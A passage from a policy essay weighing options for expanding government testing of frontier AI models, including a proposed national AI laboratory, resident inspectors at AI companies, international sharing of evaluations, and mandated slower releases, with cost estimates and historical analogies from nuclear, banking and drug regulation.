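*A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, from the Federation of American Scientists, proposes a laboratory for the Commerce Department. It would study how to measure AI models, test them for security problems and advise on export controls. A prototype with a few dozen people would cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. The federation compares the full laboratory to the Software Engineering Institute, a defence research centre with about 700 staff and an annual budget of $130 million.

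That comparison understates the laboratory's cost. The budget comes to about $186,000 per employee, roughly half the $350,000 that the Institute for Progress assumes for CAISI. At the higher figure, 700 people would cost $245 million a year. The federation reports that new PhDs at AI companies often earn twice the federal pay cap and senior researchers five times as much, so competing for them could cost even more.

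The laboratory might attract researchers by offering them more freedom. The federation argues that some are tired of company secrecy and would accept less money to choose important problems and publish their results. Irving and others left companies to work at AISI, which partly supports this argument. But the laboratory would struggle to offer that freedom if the White House could stop it from publishing, as it stopped CAISI.

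Such centres usually take about 18 months to establish. If the trend AISI measured continues, the newest models will by then complete hacking tasks about 14 times as long as those they could complete when the department announced the plan. A new laboratory is therefore a poor way to address an urgent shortage. Existing centres could help sooner, and the Federation of American Scientists has suggested using them for the classified hacking tests.

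The laboratory cannot replace the Commerce Department's own experts. Before a department creates such a centre, federal rules require it to show that it has enough expertise to evaluate the centre's work. The Federation of American Scientists wants CAISI to provide this oversight, with staff rotating between the two. It also mentions past problems with such centres, including work that drifted beyond their original purpose, contracts renewed without enough consideration of alternatives and, at the Energy Department, complaints of micromanagement. Overseeing the laboratory could take up much of the time of CAISI's few experts and leave them little for testing.

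### Resident inspectors

Governments could instead put their own employees inside AI companies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at American nuclear power plants since the late 1970s, normally at least two at each site. The inspectors can enter the plant whenever they want, and the commission moves them after several years so that they don't become too friendly with the staff. Federal bank examiners also work full-time inside the largest banks.

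AI companies change their models and internal tools constantly, so an on-site inspector could notice a risky use of a new model well before its release. Unlike METR's employees, the inspector could report everything to the government, and the company could not redact the report or end the visit.

But inspectors who work on site can miss problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The damage had developed over several years while inspectors were based at the plant. In 2012, JPMorgan Chase lost about $6.2 billion on trades made in London, although dozens of examiners worked at the bank.

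Inspectors who find a problem may still not get it fixed. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, concluded in his review that supervisors had not acted forcefully enough. AI inspectors would therefore need the power to stop a dangerous use of a model, or quick access to someone with that power.

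Resident inspectors reduce the need for government experts less than the other alternatives to a larger testing body do. If the government placed a team of six, like METR's at Anthropic, in each of five companies, it would need 30 people, as many as CAISI now employs for all its work. A smaller team could concentrate on the most important training runs, but it would need to know enough about each company to identify them.

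### Sharing the work among countries

AI testing bodies could save time by dividing the work instead of each building every test. Nine countries and the European Union belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. The network was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025, and Britain now coordinates it.

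Sharing tests could save a lot of time. AISI needed five months to build its Zero Energy range, so if ten testing bodies each built one test in that time and shared it, they would all have ten. Members also have different strengths. Japan, Korea and Kenya, for example, can check whether a model's safeguards work as well in their languages as in English. The network has agreed on common guidance and held joint exercises on language and AI agents. Britain and the United States have gone further by jointly assessing Kimi K3.

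That assessment was much easier to share than one of an unreleased American model would be. The September dispute over AISI's access shows that the American government can prevent even a close ally from seeing such a model, and most other members have no comparable access. Secret tests are also harder to share, because a leak is more likely if ten governments hold the questions.

Each country needs enough specialists to work out what foreign test results mean for its own hospitals, banks and power companies. A smaller country could do this with a handful of people if it trusted AISI or CAISI to run the tests. It could occasionally repeat one of their tests to check the results, but it would need access to the model.

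### Slower releases

Governments could also reduce how much testing they have to do in a given time by making companies slow down. One way is to require a test before each release. Another is to slow the development of new models, which Amodei proposed in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. In a passage quoted by Gyges, he called embedded evaluators "the key step for verifiability" of any promises to pace development.

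Delaying releases and pausing development have different effects. Suppose a company finishes a new model every three months and has to wait 30 days before releasing each one. Its customers will always be a month behind, but the delay will not grow, because the company can work on the next model while it waits. If it instead stopped development for a month every three months, it would lose four months of development a year.

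A required wait before release gives testers more time with each model and the company more time to repair its safeguards, but it does little about internal use. Slower development would help with both testing and internal use, and tests would stay difficult for longer, but companies would have to sacrifice much more. If METR is right that Anthropic now improves its models twice as fast as it did in 2024 and most of 2025, the company would have to halve its speed just to return to that pace.

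AI companies have not slowed down much in response to requests alone. In March 2023, thousands of people signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute calling on AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No leading laboratory announced such a pause, and Elon Musk, who signed the letter, founded the AI company xAI that year. When OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 in June 2026, it was under pressure from the White House.

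The most common objection is that China would catch up. AISI estimated in July that open-weight models, the best of which are mostly Chinese, were four to seven months behind the leading closed models in hacking. A 30-day wait would reduce that lead once, by between a seventh and a quarter, which seems reasonable for a proper test. Repeated pauses in development would be much riskier, since a company that lost four months every year could lose the whole lead within one or two years. Unlike a short wait before release, a general slowdown therefore needs China's cooperation to last.

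Slower releases would also delay the benefits of AI. Drug regulation again provides some evidence. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman found that the number of new drugs in the United States fell by more than half after Congress tightened the approval rules in 1962. He concluded that patients had lost more than they gained. But drug development also slowed in other countries, so the law probably caused only part of the decline.

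People usually reply by citing thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. It never reached the American market because Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept asking the manufacturer for better evidence. A one-month wait for an AI model would be a far smaller burden than the years a new drug spends in trials. Early access for hospitals and software makers, like that of the trusted partners in the June executive order, could reduce the burden further.

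Enforcement may be the hardest problem. Companies could describe a large improvement as a minor update, or give a model to so many selected customers that its "release" became a formality. Competitors who agreed among themselves to slow down might also break antitrust law, though a government could avoid that by imposing the rule itself. Anyone checking that a company was keeping to a slower pace would have to know how much computing power it used and what it had learned from its experiments. Anthropic treats information about computing and training as commercially sensitive, so embedded evaluators might be able to verify its promise but not show the public how they did so.

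Required tests would also increase the government's workload, at least at first. With 30 days and 10 free testers, a testing body has about 43 person-weeks, enough for two full evaluations under the earlier assumptions. The three models launched on 22 September 2026 would have needed 54 person-weeks, so at least one would have had to wait longer or be released without a complete test. If the law made it wait, the shortage of government testers would start to cost the companies money. Drug companies accepted fees in 1992 largely because slow reviews were costing them sales, and AI companies might then have a similar reason to pay for a larger testing body.
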